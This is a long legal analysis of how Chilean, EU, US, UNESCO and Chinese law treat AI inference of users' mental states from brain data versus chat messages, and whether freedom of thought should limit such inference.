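This argument is too broad, because a signature, an exam answer and a game of chess also come from brain activity, so almost any record of human behaviour would qualify. The paragraph requires Congress to protect brain activity "especially", which makes sense only if some information about people does not come from it in the relevant sense. The drafting history also weakens her argument, because the senators knew about inference from behavioural data but designed the reform mainly for brain devices.

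*Girardi* contains broader language that she could quote. The judges wrote that the state must pay special attention to technologies that involve ever more aspects of the person, including some that nobody could have known a few years ago. They also referred to protecting human integrity "in its totality", including privacy. A model that detects low mood in messages about sleep arguably fits that description. But when the Court explained why Insight needed an official examination, it relied on the headset's recording of the brain's electrical activity.

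She might do better to rely on the paragraph's general duty to respect psychic integrity, which applies whether or not a device touches the head. She would have to show that estimating her mood interfered with her integrity. If the chatbot had used the score to frighten her into buying something, she would have a plausible case. If the company only stored the score and sent it to an insurer, she mainly lost privacy and insurance cover.

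Companies can also mix the two sources. If the app's developers had trained its language model by comparing volunteers' messages with recordings of their brain activity, the model's accuracy would depend partly on the volunteers' brain data. Her score in (b) would still come from her messages, because the app would use none of her brain data. If the app combined her headset recording with her messages, the score would derive at least partly from her brain activity, and a court should treat it like (a). Otherwise a company could avoid the special protection by adding a few lines of text to each recording.

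*Girardi*'s rule on research consent extends to chat messages more easily than the rest of the ruling. If the company used her conversations to study how people with low mood write, it would arguably be carrying out research on human beings, as Emotiv was. Accepting the app's terms would not be enough to consent to that research. This depends on a court following *Girardi*'s reading of Law 20.120, which Belisario and colleagues dispute.

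### Privacy law covers both scores

Article 19(4) of the constitution protects private life and personal data, whatever the source of the data. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Chile* explains that anyone can bring a *recurso de protección* if an arbitrary or illegal act causes a "privation, disturbance or threat" to their rights under the article. The woman could therefore use the same procedure as Girardi in (b), but she would have to rely on privacy instead of the special protection for brain information.

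The detailed rules are in Law 19.628. It defines sensitive data to include information about people's physical or moral characteristics, habits, beliefs and physical or mental health. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues explain that a company may process such data only if a statute allows it or the person consents. A score that the app labels "possible depression" is information about mental health, whether it comes from a headset or from messages. "Low mood today" is less clear, because everyone has bad days. Using the score to decide on life insurance makes it look more like health data.

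She could also ask the company to correct or delete the score. Correction may be difficult because, unlike deletion, it would require her to show that her mood that evening was better than 30 out of 100, and the best evidence would be her own word.

Law 19.628 is weak mainly because only the people whose data are at stake enforce it. Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales* (2026) notes that Law 19.628 created no supervisory authority or administrative penalties. The woman may not know that the score exists, and without an authority to inspect the company's systems, she is unlikely to find out.

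### What Law 21.719 changes, and when

Law 21.719, which Chile published on 13 December 2024, rewrites almost all of the 1999 law and follows the GDPR closely. It creates a data protection agency that can inspect and fine companies. The law also applies to companies outside Chile that offer goods or services to people there, even free of charge (Diario Oficial, 2024), so it would cover a foreign chatbot company as well as a headset maker like Emotiv.

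The new law's list of sensitive data includes health and biometric data, political and trade union membership, and ideological, philosophical and religious convictions. It has no separate category for brain data, moods or intentions. Companies generally need express consent to process sensitive data, with exceptions for cases such as medical emergencies. An inferred mental state gets this stronger protection if it reveals something on the list, such as an illness or a political conviction. A guess that someone is bored or wants new shoes would normally be ordinary personal data.

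The law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates, analyses or predicts things about a person, including their health, preferences, interests and behaviour. It does not ban profiling. People may object to automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that have legal effects on them or significantly affect them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has expressly consented or a statute provides for it. Even then, the company must protect the person's rights to an explanation, human involvement and a review of the decision.

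These rules could help the woman challenge the insurer's refusal in both (a) and (b). They would help her less in challenging the score itself. If the app calculated the score but nobody used it to make a significant decision, she would have to rely on the general rules on consent, purpose and deletion.

The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, a date the Diario Oficial (2026) still gave that September. By then the agency had no leadership, because the Senate had rejected the nominees for its council in May. On 1 September the government introduced a bill to postpone the law to 1 December 2027. Carey's *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that the bill would also enlarge the council from three members to five and let the agency issue written warnings to any organisation, not only small companies, during the first year.

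In October a committee voted unanimously for the postponement bill, which did not alter companies' substantive duties, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026) reported that the bill advanced later that month with an earlier start date, October 2027. Congress approved the delay in November, and 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) gives the new date as 15 October 2027. On 19 November El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the bill as ready to become law and said it allowed the agency's council to be appointed early.

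Under that timetable, the woman has to rely on the 1999 law until October 2027.

| Legal question | (a) Score from a headset | (b) Score from chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| Does the special protection for brain information apply? | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Has psychic integrity been violated? | Arguable, with some support from *Girardi* | Hard to show unless someone uses the score to harm or pressure her |
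| Do the constitutional rights to privacy and data protection apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the score sensitive data? | Yes, if it reveals a health condition | Yes, if it reveals a health condition |
| Can she challenge the insurer's automated refusal under Law 21.719? | Yes, subject to exceptions, once the law applies | Yes, subject to exceptions, once the law applies |

The headset score's special constitutional status has made little practical difference so far, because Congress has not passed the statute that would define it. Once Law 21.719 applies, the woman would rely on mostly the same rules against either company. If Congress then passed the neurorights bill, the headset company might need medical authorisation and stricter consent, while the chatbot company could produce the same score without either.

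### The AI bill

A separate, general AI bill that the government introduced in May 2024 (Boletín 16.821-19) could narrow that gap. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts AI systems by risk and prohibits the most dangerous uses. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

As introduced, the bill would ban systems that use subliminal techniques to get people to act in ways that harm their physical or mental health, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to cause harmful behaviour. It would also ban AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces, schools, border control and criminal justice. Amendments may change this list.

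A ban on emotion inference at work would protect the call-centre operator whose employer makes her wear a headband. It would also protect her if the employer inferred stress from her chat messages, unless the final text limited the ban to biometric data such as faces and voices. The workplace ban would not cover the woman who uses the wellbeing app at home, and the ban on manipulation would help her only if the app had tried to change her behaviour in a harmful way. Her claim against the insurer would still depend on data protection law.

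## Which laws elsewhere limit or require the inference of mental states?

Chile's constitution gives a mood score from a headset protection that it almost certainly does not give the same score from chat messages. Elsewhere, some laws apply because of the kind of data a system uses, and others because of what it infers or what people do with the result. A few laws require companies to look for signs of distress in their users.

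These laws can be compared by how they would treat one score. A warehouse worker in Rotterdam tells colleagues on the company's chat system that he sleeps badly and dreads every shift. An AI system reads the messages and rates him 70 per cent likely to be depressed, and his manager sees the rating.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to the companies that sell such systems and to the employers and schools that use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that these systems are unreliable because people express emotion differently across cultures and situations. They add that the systems can also intrude on privacy,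 dignity and freedom of thought, and that workers and students are in a weak position to object. The Guidelines mention freedom of thought only briefly, and the ban applies whether or not a system interferes with it.

The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, so the ban also covers volunteers, the self-employed and job applicants. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry, but the ban does not cover tracking its customers' anger. A language-learning app may infer the emotions of someone who chose to use it, but not of a student whose school requires it. Exam software may track a student's eyes to catch cheating, but it may not measure how anxious the student is.

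"Emotion" has a broad meaning too, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by claiming to detect an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Software infers an emotion if it concludes that a newsreader is happy, but not if it only counts her smiles. The ban does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system may warn a lorry driver who is getting tired.

It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face during video calls that she intends to resign. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions. The European Commission's guidelines support that view by referring to "emotions or intentions"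 when they explain the ban, but never define an intention. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether a mood counts as an emotion.

### Why written messages fall outside the ban

The Rotterdam worker faces a more basic obstacle, which is that the guidelines confine the ban to inferences from biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data can come from faces, voices, heartbeats, a person's way of walking and electrical recordings of the brain, but not from the content of a written message. According to the European Commission, the ban covers software that infers emotion from the way a person types but not software that infers it from the wording of a text.

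On this reading, the ban stops the employer from inferring the worker's mood from the rhythm of his typing, but not from the sentence "I dread every shift". This is odd if the purpose is to protect workers from intrusion, because the sentence probably reveals more. The ban makes more sense as a rule against unreliable science, since what people write about their feelings is often better evidence than their movements.

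Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, so there is some room to dispute the European Commission's view, in its guidelines, that the ban covers only inferences from such data. The Commission takes this limit from the definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the ban does not use, and argues that the Act's rules on emotion should all have a similar scope. Recital 44 of the Act, which explains the ban, also refers to inferences from biometric data. A worker could reply that the legislature would have used the defined term if it had wanted the same limit. The Commission's argument is probably stronger, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

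Even the meaning of "biometric data" is disputed. The GDPR uses the term only for data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, and the guidelines apply the broader definition to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14 of the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. Under the narrower definition, the ban might not cover software that detects anger in a voice but cannot identify the speaker.

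The Act makes a similar distinction for beliefs. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that categorise people individually by their biometric data to infer characteristics such as their political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. A social media platform therefore may not infer users' politics from the faces in their photographs to send them political messages. But the guidelines exclude social media activity from biometric categorisation, so the platform would not breach this ban by analysing what users post. The ban also would not protect the bus driver whose employer inferred from his work messages that he planned to join a union. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems also exclude scanning text for extreme political opinions from the rules on biometric categorisation.

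### The medical and safety exceptions

The warehouse company might replace its text analysis with software that analyses workers' voices, and claim that it wants to help those who are depressed. This defence would fail under the guidelines, which limit the medical exception to therapeutic uses of CE-marked medical devices, products whose makers have declared that they meet EU requirements. The ban still covers general monitoring of stress and systems that look for burnout or depression at work.

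However, one of the guidelines' examples states that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. Depression is an illness, so the company could argue that its software never inferred an emotion. The specific statement about depression is the better guide to what the European Commission meant, but it is hard to reconcile with this example.

The safety exception covers threats to life and health, not to property. An employer may measure the stress of people who handle dangerous chemicals if high stress would create a specific danger, but may not use the readings to judge their performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. The guidelines suggest obtaining a written expert opinion first.

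The guidelines also allow call centres to use emotion recognition for personal training, as long as the results are not shared with human resources staff and do not affect the working relationship. Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training, so a court might not accept the guidelines' exception.

### Emotion recognition outside work and education

Elsewhere, the AI Act generally permits emotion recognition from biometric data but classifies it as high-risk, which imposes duties such as human oversight. *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, from heise online, reports that the draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover smartwatch software that detects feelings while tracking data such as heart rate.

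Article 50(3) also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. In its July 2026 guidelines on this duty, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a message before a computer game telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The notice must come no later than the first exposure. The AI Act does not require it to explain why the system is in use, but data protection law requires that information. Where the law permits it, and subject to safeguards, police may use such systems without telling people.

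A notice does not make an unlawful system lawful. More importantly for chatbots, the duty to notify covers only emotion recognition from biometric data. The online shop whose assistant inferred from a man's typed messages that he was lonely would not have to notify him under Article 50(3).

The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act also include those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. This category does not require the use of biometric data, so it could cover the Rotterdam score if the company uses it to manage staff.

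The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the bans on emotion inference and crime prediction unchanged. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It postponed the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that introduces emotion recognition before the deadline could therefore avoid the main high-risk duties for years.

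### Predicting crimes from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on a person's traits and characteristics to assess the risk that the person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't require the system to use biometric data, so it can cover inferences from purchases, posts or friendships.

The guidelines describe a police system that predicts terrorism only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another system assesses children partly by the risk scores of their siblings and friends, and police then register and monitor the children. The European Commission considers the first system presumably prohibited and the second likely to be.

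The ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. In one of the guidelines' examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. The police may then use AI to combine location-based crime predictions with records of the suspects' cars. What someone writes about a crime can therefore justify further analysis. If a model inferred criminal intention from ordinary messages, that would probably be profiling, and police could not rely on it alone. They also could not avoid the ban by adding a token fact, because the guidelines require any additional evidence to be real, substantial and meaningful.

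This is close to Shaheed's proposed freedom from punishment for inferred thoughts, because it protects people who have not yet done anything. The guidelines connect it instead to the presumption of innocence.

The ban does not cover software that predicts crime in a neighbourhood without assessing individuals, or public authorities' predictions of administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. It applies to private companies mainly when they act for the police or when the law requires them to assess criminal risk, as it requires banks to look for money laundering. It generally does not apply to a company that profiles people in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests. It therefore probably would not cover the employer in the earlier example, whose detector looked for staff who meant to leak documents, even though most of the people the detector flagged were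 innocent.

### When EU data protection law treats an inference as sensitive

Data protection law helps the Rotterdam worker more, because it applies whether the score comes from his words, his voice or his brain. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of special categories of personal data, such as data about political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation and health, including mental health. An organisation may process these data only if one of the article's exceptions applies, such as explicit consent.

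The Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories of data broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to file declarations of interests, which an ethics commission published online. The declarations named the person's spouse or partner, and readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly, through comparison or deduction, belongs in the special categories.

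In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court applied Article 9 to records of visits to websites and apps that can reveal sensitive characteristics. It added that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. The warehouse company therefore could not avoid Article 9 by showing that the worker was never depressed.

Under *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), information can be health data even if what it reveals about someone's health is only probable. A German pharmacist had sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court held that the order details were health data even though a customer might have been buying for someone else. It was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer. By the same reasoning, a label of "70 per cent likely to be depressed" should count as health data. None of these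 cases involved a model that assesses someone's mind, but an explicit label about depression is easier to classify than a partner's name or a medicine order.

It is hard to say where this approach stops, because the Court has not set a level of probability below which an inference is no longer sensitive. A good enough model could deduce an illness or a political opinion from almost any long chat history. If the possibility of deduction were enough, companies would have to treat most conversations as sensitive before anyone had analysed them. The ruling in *Meta* would also tend to bring more conversations under Article 9. The Court held there that the article applies to a whole collection of data if the company gathers it together, cannot separate the contents, and at least one item is sensitive.

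Article 9 of the GDPR does not list boredom, loneliness or a plan to resign, so a score for any of them would normally be ordinary personal data. The GDPR still restricts such a score. Before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority did not classify the voice data as a special category. The authority relied on the GDPR's general rules and required a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position.

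Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a score automatically and a lender relies heavily on it. If an outside firm had calculated the Rotterdam score and the warehouse company had dismissed the worker largely because of it, the same reasoning could make the firm responsible for an automated decision.

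The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows companies to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. It did not change what counts as sensitive and otherwise left the GDPR unaffected. The European Commission separately proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. A leaked draft would have confined most special categories to data that reveal a characteristic directly, which would have reversed much of C-184/20, but the published proposal omitted this change.

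### Neural-data laws in the United States

In American states, whether these laws apply depends mostly on the source of the data. Colorado's 2024 amendment to its privacy act protects neural data, which it defines as information that comes from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. California's amendment of the same year also covers both parts of the nervous system but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". Horiuchi says this kind of boundary is clear to administer, since regulators can find the protected data at the device that records them. It also keeps everyday impressions of other people out of the law. But it lets companies avoid the special protection by producing a comparable score from text.

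Colorado's act protects neural data only as a type of "biological data", which it defines as data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. A headband company that records brain activity only to estimate moods could argue that the act does not cover its recordings.

Two other states followed in 2025. Montana added neurotechnology data to its genetic privacy law, and Connecticut added neural data to the sensitive data in its general privacy act. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm could fall under California's definition but not Connecticut's.

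California's general privacy rules still cover behavioural inferences, although the exclusion denies them the extra protection given to data from a headset. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone's psychological trends, attitudes or behaviour are personal information. If the Rotterdam worker lived in California and his employer were large enough for the act to apply, he could ask to see the score. He could also argue that it is sensitive information about his health, which would let him limit some uses of it.

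Colorado goes further for consumers. Its privacy regulations generally require companies to get consent to process "sensitive data inferences", which include conclusions about a person's mental health condition drawn from other personal data. The rule depends on what the company infers, so it covers a depression score whether it comes from chat messages or a headband. But Colorado's act does not protect people as employees, so it would help the user of a wellbeing app but not the warehouse worker.

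The United States has no general federal privacy statute. The MIND Act, a bill that three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and to recommend rules. The study would also cover other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and voice. The bill would not itself give people new rights over scores that estimate their mental states.

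### UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology at a meeting in Samarkand. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base national policies on.

The Recommendation goes beyond neural data. As Horiuchi explains, paragraph 17 calls for consistent ethical principles for neurotechnology and for neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. Paragraph 83 recommends flexible rules tiered by risk, so duties under these principles can differ by data source. In paragraphs 85 and 86, UNESCO asks states to consider treating all these data as sensitive. Those paragraphs also address companies that make access to goods or services depend on such data, share the data without a proper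 legal basis or explicit consent, or use them for targeted advertising without free and informed consent.

It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary text. A UNESCO brochure lists eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance, all measurements of the body, as examples of data that can be used to infer mental states. The words "non-neural data" also fit a chat log, and limiting them to bodily signals would recreate the gap that paragraph 17 seems meant to close. But a government that wanted to exclude text could cite those examples.

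The Recommendation also treats freedom of thought mainly as the choice of whether to use a device. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* summarises the principle as a right to decide at any time, with free and informed consent, whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it. The Rotterdam worker never faced that choice, because his employer did not need a device. UNESCO's provisions on sensitive data are more useful to him, once a state has put them into law.

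### Laws that require providers to detect distress

Some recent laws require companies to look for mental states that privacy laws discourage them from inferring. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and report each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information about users. A similar New York law requires reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm.

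China's internet regulator proposed broader duties in draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service while protecting their privacy, and intervene if a user showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact.

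These two approaches require different amounts of inference. California's duty to refer a user depends on what the user expresses, so a company can often comply by recognising a statement. Users seldom say they are dependent, so a provider would have to infer it from how often they return, how late they stay and what they say about the rest of their lives. That means building the kind of user model that privacy laws try to restrict.

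The case for requiring detection is strongest when someone's life is in danger. A company that offers emotional companionship to millions of people has some responsibility to notice their despair, and a chatbot that ignored a suicidal message to protect the user's privacy would fail the user badly. But because few users are suicidal at any given time, most alarms are likely to be false, and an unnecessary call to a guardian could expose a teenager to an abusive parent or lead users to hide their feelings.

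A safety system built for California can conflict with EU data protection law. In the EU, a label that marks a user as suicidal would normally be health data, so a provider would need explicit consent or another exception under the GDPR. The exception for protecting someone's life covers such data only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, which many distressed users are not. A national law that required detection for reasons of substantial public interest could provide an exception if it contained suitable safeguards. Without such a law, a company that used its Californian system in Europe could have difficulty justifying the records it creates.

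Laws that limit the inference of mental states and laws that require it conflict less than they seem to when they concern different relationships. An employer that secretly screens its staff for depression has power over their pay and an obvious temptation to misuse the result. A chatbot that offers a crisis line in response to a suicidal message uses the inference to help the user. That inference would become harmful if the provider kept the label "suicidal" in a long-term profile after the emergency and used it to choose advertisements, or sold it to an insurer. To prevent this kind of reuse, the EU guidelines prohibit using data collected by workplace safety systems for any other purpose.

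### One depression score under each law

The table compares a score of "70 per cent likely to be depressed" from written messages with the same score from a headband that records brain activity. The person scored is an employee where the law concerns work, and otherwise the user of an app or chatbot.

| Law | Score from written messages | Score from a headband |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(f): emotions at work and in education | Outside the ban, on the European Commission's reading | Banned, according to the guidelines, unless a narrow medical or safety exception applies |
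| AI Act, Article 50(3): notice of emotion recognition | No notice required | Notice required if the system infers emotions |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d): crime prediction | Banned only if someone predicts a crime solely from such profiling | Same |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Sensitive health data | Sensitive health data |
| Colorado's privacy act | Sensitive inference about a consumer's mental health | Same, and the recording is protected neural data if used for identification |
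| California Consumer Privacy Act | Personal information and arguably sensitive health information, but not neural data | The recording is sensitive neural data, and the score arguably is too |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | States should consider treating the data as sensitive, though the "non-neural" category may be read narrowly | States should consider treating the data as sensitive |
| California's companion-chatbot law | No duty to calculate the score, but a duty to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts | Same |
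| China's 2025 draft rules | Could help a provider meet the proposed duty to assess users' emotions | Same, though the draft does not require a brain device |

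## Should freedom of thought constrain AI systems that model their users?

Most of the rules that now limit mental-state inference belong to data protection, consumer or product law. Legislatures can amend those rules, and many contain exceptions. Freedom of thought has no exceptions, which is why some human rights lawyers want to apply it to AI systems that model their users. This also makes the right hard to apply, because a court that found an interference could not then consider whether it was useful, harmless or kind.

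Suppose a man who has lost his job asks a chat assistant how to apply for housing benefit. It lists three documents to upload, and he replies, "Great, another form." The assistant treats this as sarcasm, infers he is fed up and wants the quickest route, and replaces its explanations with a checklist. His city's housing office uses the same language model to read applicants' messages and rate how likely each applicant is to be planning to hide income.

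### The problem with an absolute right

If freedom of thought covers all inference, it leads to an awkward argument:

1. Freedom of thought is absolute, so nothing can justify an interference with it.
2. Inferring what someone thinks without their permission interferes with their freedom of thought.
3. Juries, doctors and chat assistants regularly infer what people think without their permission.

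If inferring mental states were always unjustifiable, a jury could not decide whether a defendant meant to kill, a doctor could not note that a patient who says he is fine seems depressed, and an AI assistant could not notice a user's sarcasm. Wang and colleagues prepared their study of everyday AI using a list of seven kinds of mental state, including intentions, beliefs, emotions and the understanding of non-literal meanings. An assistant that inferred none of these could hardly hold a conversation.

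Almost nobody would accept that conclusion, and the third premise is plainly true, so one of the other premises has to change. The quickest fix is to drop the second and hold that only compulsion interferes with thought. The assistant would then not interfere with freedom of thought, but the housing office could be challenged only under rights that a state may limit. The office would argue that fraud is expensive and that its scoring is proportionate. It might well succeed, since Ligthart and colleagues list secret surveillance and DNA testing among the interferences with privacy that states have been able to justify.

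The argument applies equally to every inference. Most proposed solutions are meant to distinguish the assistant's guess about sarcasm from the office's guess about dishonesty, and criminal courts already make a similar distinction.

### How criminal courts deal with intent

Juries infer what defendants were thinking without their consent. Suppose a shopper walks out of a department store with an umbrella she has not paid for. She is not a thief if she forgot that it was hanging on her arm, but she probably is if she tore off the security tag and pushed the umbrella up her sleeve. The jury watches the camera footage and infers what she had in mind, even if her lawyer spent two days trying to prevent it.

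The legal tradition behind freedom of thought never included an objection to this kind of inference. In the passage Pin quotes, Blackstone writes that no court can search the heart, but he makes an exception for intentions "as they are demonstrated by outward actions".

Gabriel Mendlow's article *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* offers a reason for drawing the line there. He argues that people have a right of mental integrity, meaning freedom from direct and forcible manipulation of the mind. He combines this with what he calls the Enforceability Constraint, which says that a state may punish a type of wrong only if it may also use direct force to stop it. A guard may take the umbrella back by force, so the state may punish the theft. But forcibly removing the shopper's plan to steal would violate her mental integrity, so the state may not punish the plan alone. Her intention still matters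 at the trial because it determines whether the act was a theft.

The requirement to prove intent also protects defendants. If the jury cannot tell whether the shopper forgot about the umbrella, it has to acquit her. A court barred from considering state of mind would have to convict absent-minded people or stop convicting anyone of theft.

None of this helps the housing office much. The man has asked about forms, and there is no act for his supposed intention to explain. The office is searching a population for people who might have a certain thought, whereas the jury is trying to understand something one person did.

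Some criminal laws come close to the office's approach. Shaheed is concerned about terrorism offences that apply long before anyone attempts an attack, such as opening online material that a terrorist might find useful. The less a defendant has done, the more the case depends on what the court believes he was thinking. If prosecutors could support such a charge with a model's estimate of his intentions, the court might in effect try him for his thoughts, with the act as little more than an excuse.

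### An absolute core

One solution is to keep the right to freedom of thought absolute but apply it only to serious interferences, leaving lesser ones to qualified rights. Human rights law often works like this. Ligthart and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jonas Christoffersen, who describes absolute rights as giving narrower protection than qualified rights, but at a higher level.

They use the example of a gun licence to show why context matters. Few people object if the authorities ask an applicant about his emotions and intentions and refuse him a licence because of his answers. Most legal systems would not let a prosecutor force him to give the same answers at a criminal trial. The mental states are the same in both cases, but a conviction is far worse for him than being refused a licence.

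The housing office falls somewhere between the two. It may ask the man about his income, just as the licensing authority may ask about his state of mind. But he cannot respond to a score he does not know about the way he can consider and answer a question on a form. Losing his home would also hurt him much more than losing a hobby.

Other scholars would let states limit the right itself. *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* argues that the right is not completely absolute under existing law and should not become so. Rollnert-Liern (2026), writing in a Spanish constitutional law journal, examines both approaches and proposes to keep calling the right absolute, but to treat the word as a statement of the right's primacy and a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that an interference was unlawful unless the state persuaded it otherwise.

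A presumption of that kind could give way when it is most needed, after a terrorist attack or during a war. Governments then have their most persuasive arguments for examining people's thoughts, and judges are least inclined to refuse them. A right that no emergency can suspend exists for those moments. Christoph Bublitz defends a strong right on historical grounds. *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, a Nathanson Centre report on one of his lectures, says he traced the drafting of Article 18 to show that its drafters saw freedom of thought as a particularly strong right from the beginning. The history is good evidence of how much they valued the right, but weaker evidence of what they would have thought about inference from chat messages, which they had no reason to consider.

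Philosophers often doubt that any moral right is absolute. Ligthart and colleagues quote Kimberley Brownlee's remark that when the stakes are high enough "we all tend to become consequentialists", but they still see value in the law treating a few rights as absolute, such as the right not to be tortured. Treating a right as absolute spares officials and judges from deciding, under pressure, whether a case is an exception.

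A severity threshold keeps that advantage, which a rebuttable presumption mostly gives up. Under a threshold, the judge considers what happened to the man, not how much money the office saved. But developers will have no clear way to tell in advance whether a feature crosses the threshold until courts have decided a fair number of cases, and so far they have decided almost none.

### Banning the punishment and not the inference

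Another approach is to allow people to infer thoughts but absolutely prohibit punishing anyone for them. Shaheed describes the freedom from punishment for mere thoughts as widely accepted. It applies whether or not the authorities identified the thought correctly, so nobody would have to decide how accurate a model must be before it "reads" a mind. The ban would not restrict the inferences that juries, doctors and chat assistants make. The housing office could calculate its scores but could not refuse anyone a home because of them.

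It is hard to decide what counts as punishment. The office would say it was preventing fraud, not punishing anyone. It might also delay the man's payments for six weeks while it ran extra checks, rather than refuse them outright, and by then he could be homeless.

The ban cannot simply cover every disadvantage. Doctors sometimes detain a patient because they infer that he intends to kill himself. According to Shaheed, the UN Human Rights Committee accepts that forced treatment may be necessary to prevent serious harm, but only as a last resort, for the shortest appropriate time and with legal safeguards. If any loss of liberty based on an inferred intention were a punishment for thought, no safeguard could make such detention lawful. If only criminal penalties counted as punishment, the ban would not cover the delayed payments. A definition based on purpose would allow the doctors to detain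 the patient, but the housing office would also claim a preventive purpose. A court would have to consider whether the decision-maker had any evidence besides the supposed thought, and whether the person could contest the decision promptly.

A ban on punishment would also leave the scores stored. The man may never learn why his payments were late. A future government could use the same records for something worse than fraud control, and a rule on use would work only if that government chose to follow it.

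| Approach | Jury infers a shopper's intent | Assistant infers sarcasm | Housing office scores applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inference without permission interferes with thought | Unlawful | Unlawful if the state must prevent it | Unlawful |
| Only compulsion interferes with thought | Lawful | Lawful | Privacy law decides |
| Absolute protection above a severity threshold | Lawful | Lawful | Depends on what the score reveals and what applicants stand to lose |
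| Absolute ban on punishing inferred thoughts | Lawful, because the court punishes an act | Lawful | Scoring is lawful, but penalising someone for the score is not |

These approaches can work together. A state could prohibit punishment for inferred thoughts, give absolute protection against the most serious intrusions and leave ordinary user models to privacy law. Most of the assistant's behaviour would then raise no question of freedom of thought.

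### Governments, companies and the same model

The Covenant binds states, so the man could rely on it directly against the housing office but not against the company behind the chat assistant. However, Shaheed notes that, according to UN treaty bodies, every state has three kinds of human rights duties, which are to respect, protect and fulfil rights. The office must respect the man's freedom of thought. If the assistant's provider sold its profile of him to landlords, the state's duty to protect him from the company would apply.

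An absolute duty to refrain is easy to describe, since a government can always comply by not acting. No government can guarantee that every company will avoid interfering with people's thoughts, so its duty to protect can sensibly require only reasonable laws and serious enforcement. Reading freedom of thought as a duty to regulate therefore avoids much of the original problem. A legislature can permit an assistant to notice sarcasm and forbid its provider to sell the resulting profile, without treating the two as equally bad. But Shaheed's consultees pointed out that regulation is also dangerous, because a state that decides what free thinking requires may end up controlling what people read.

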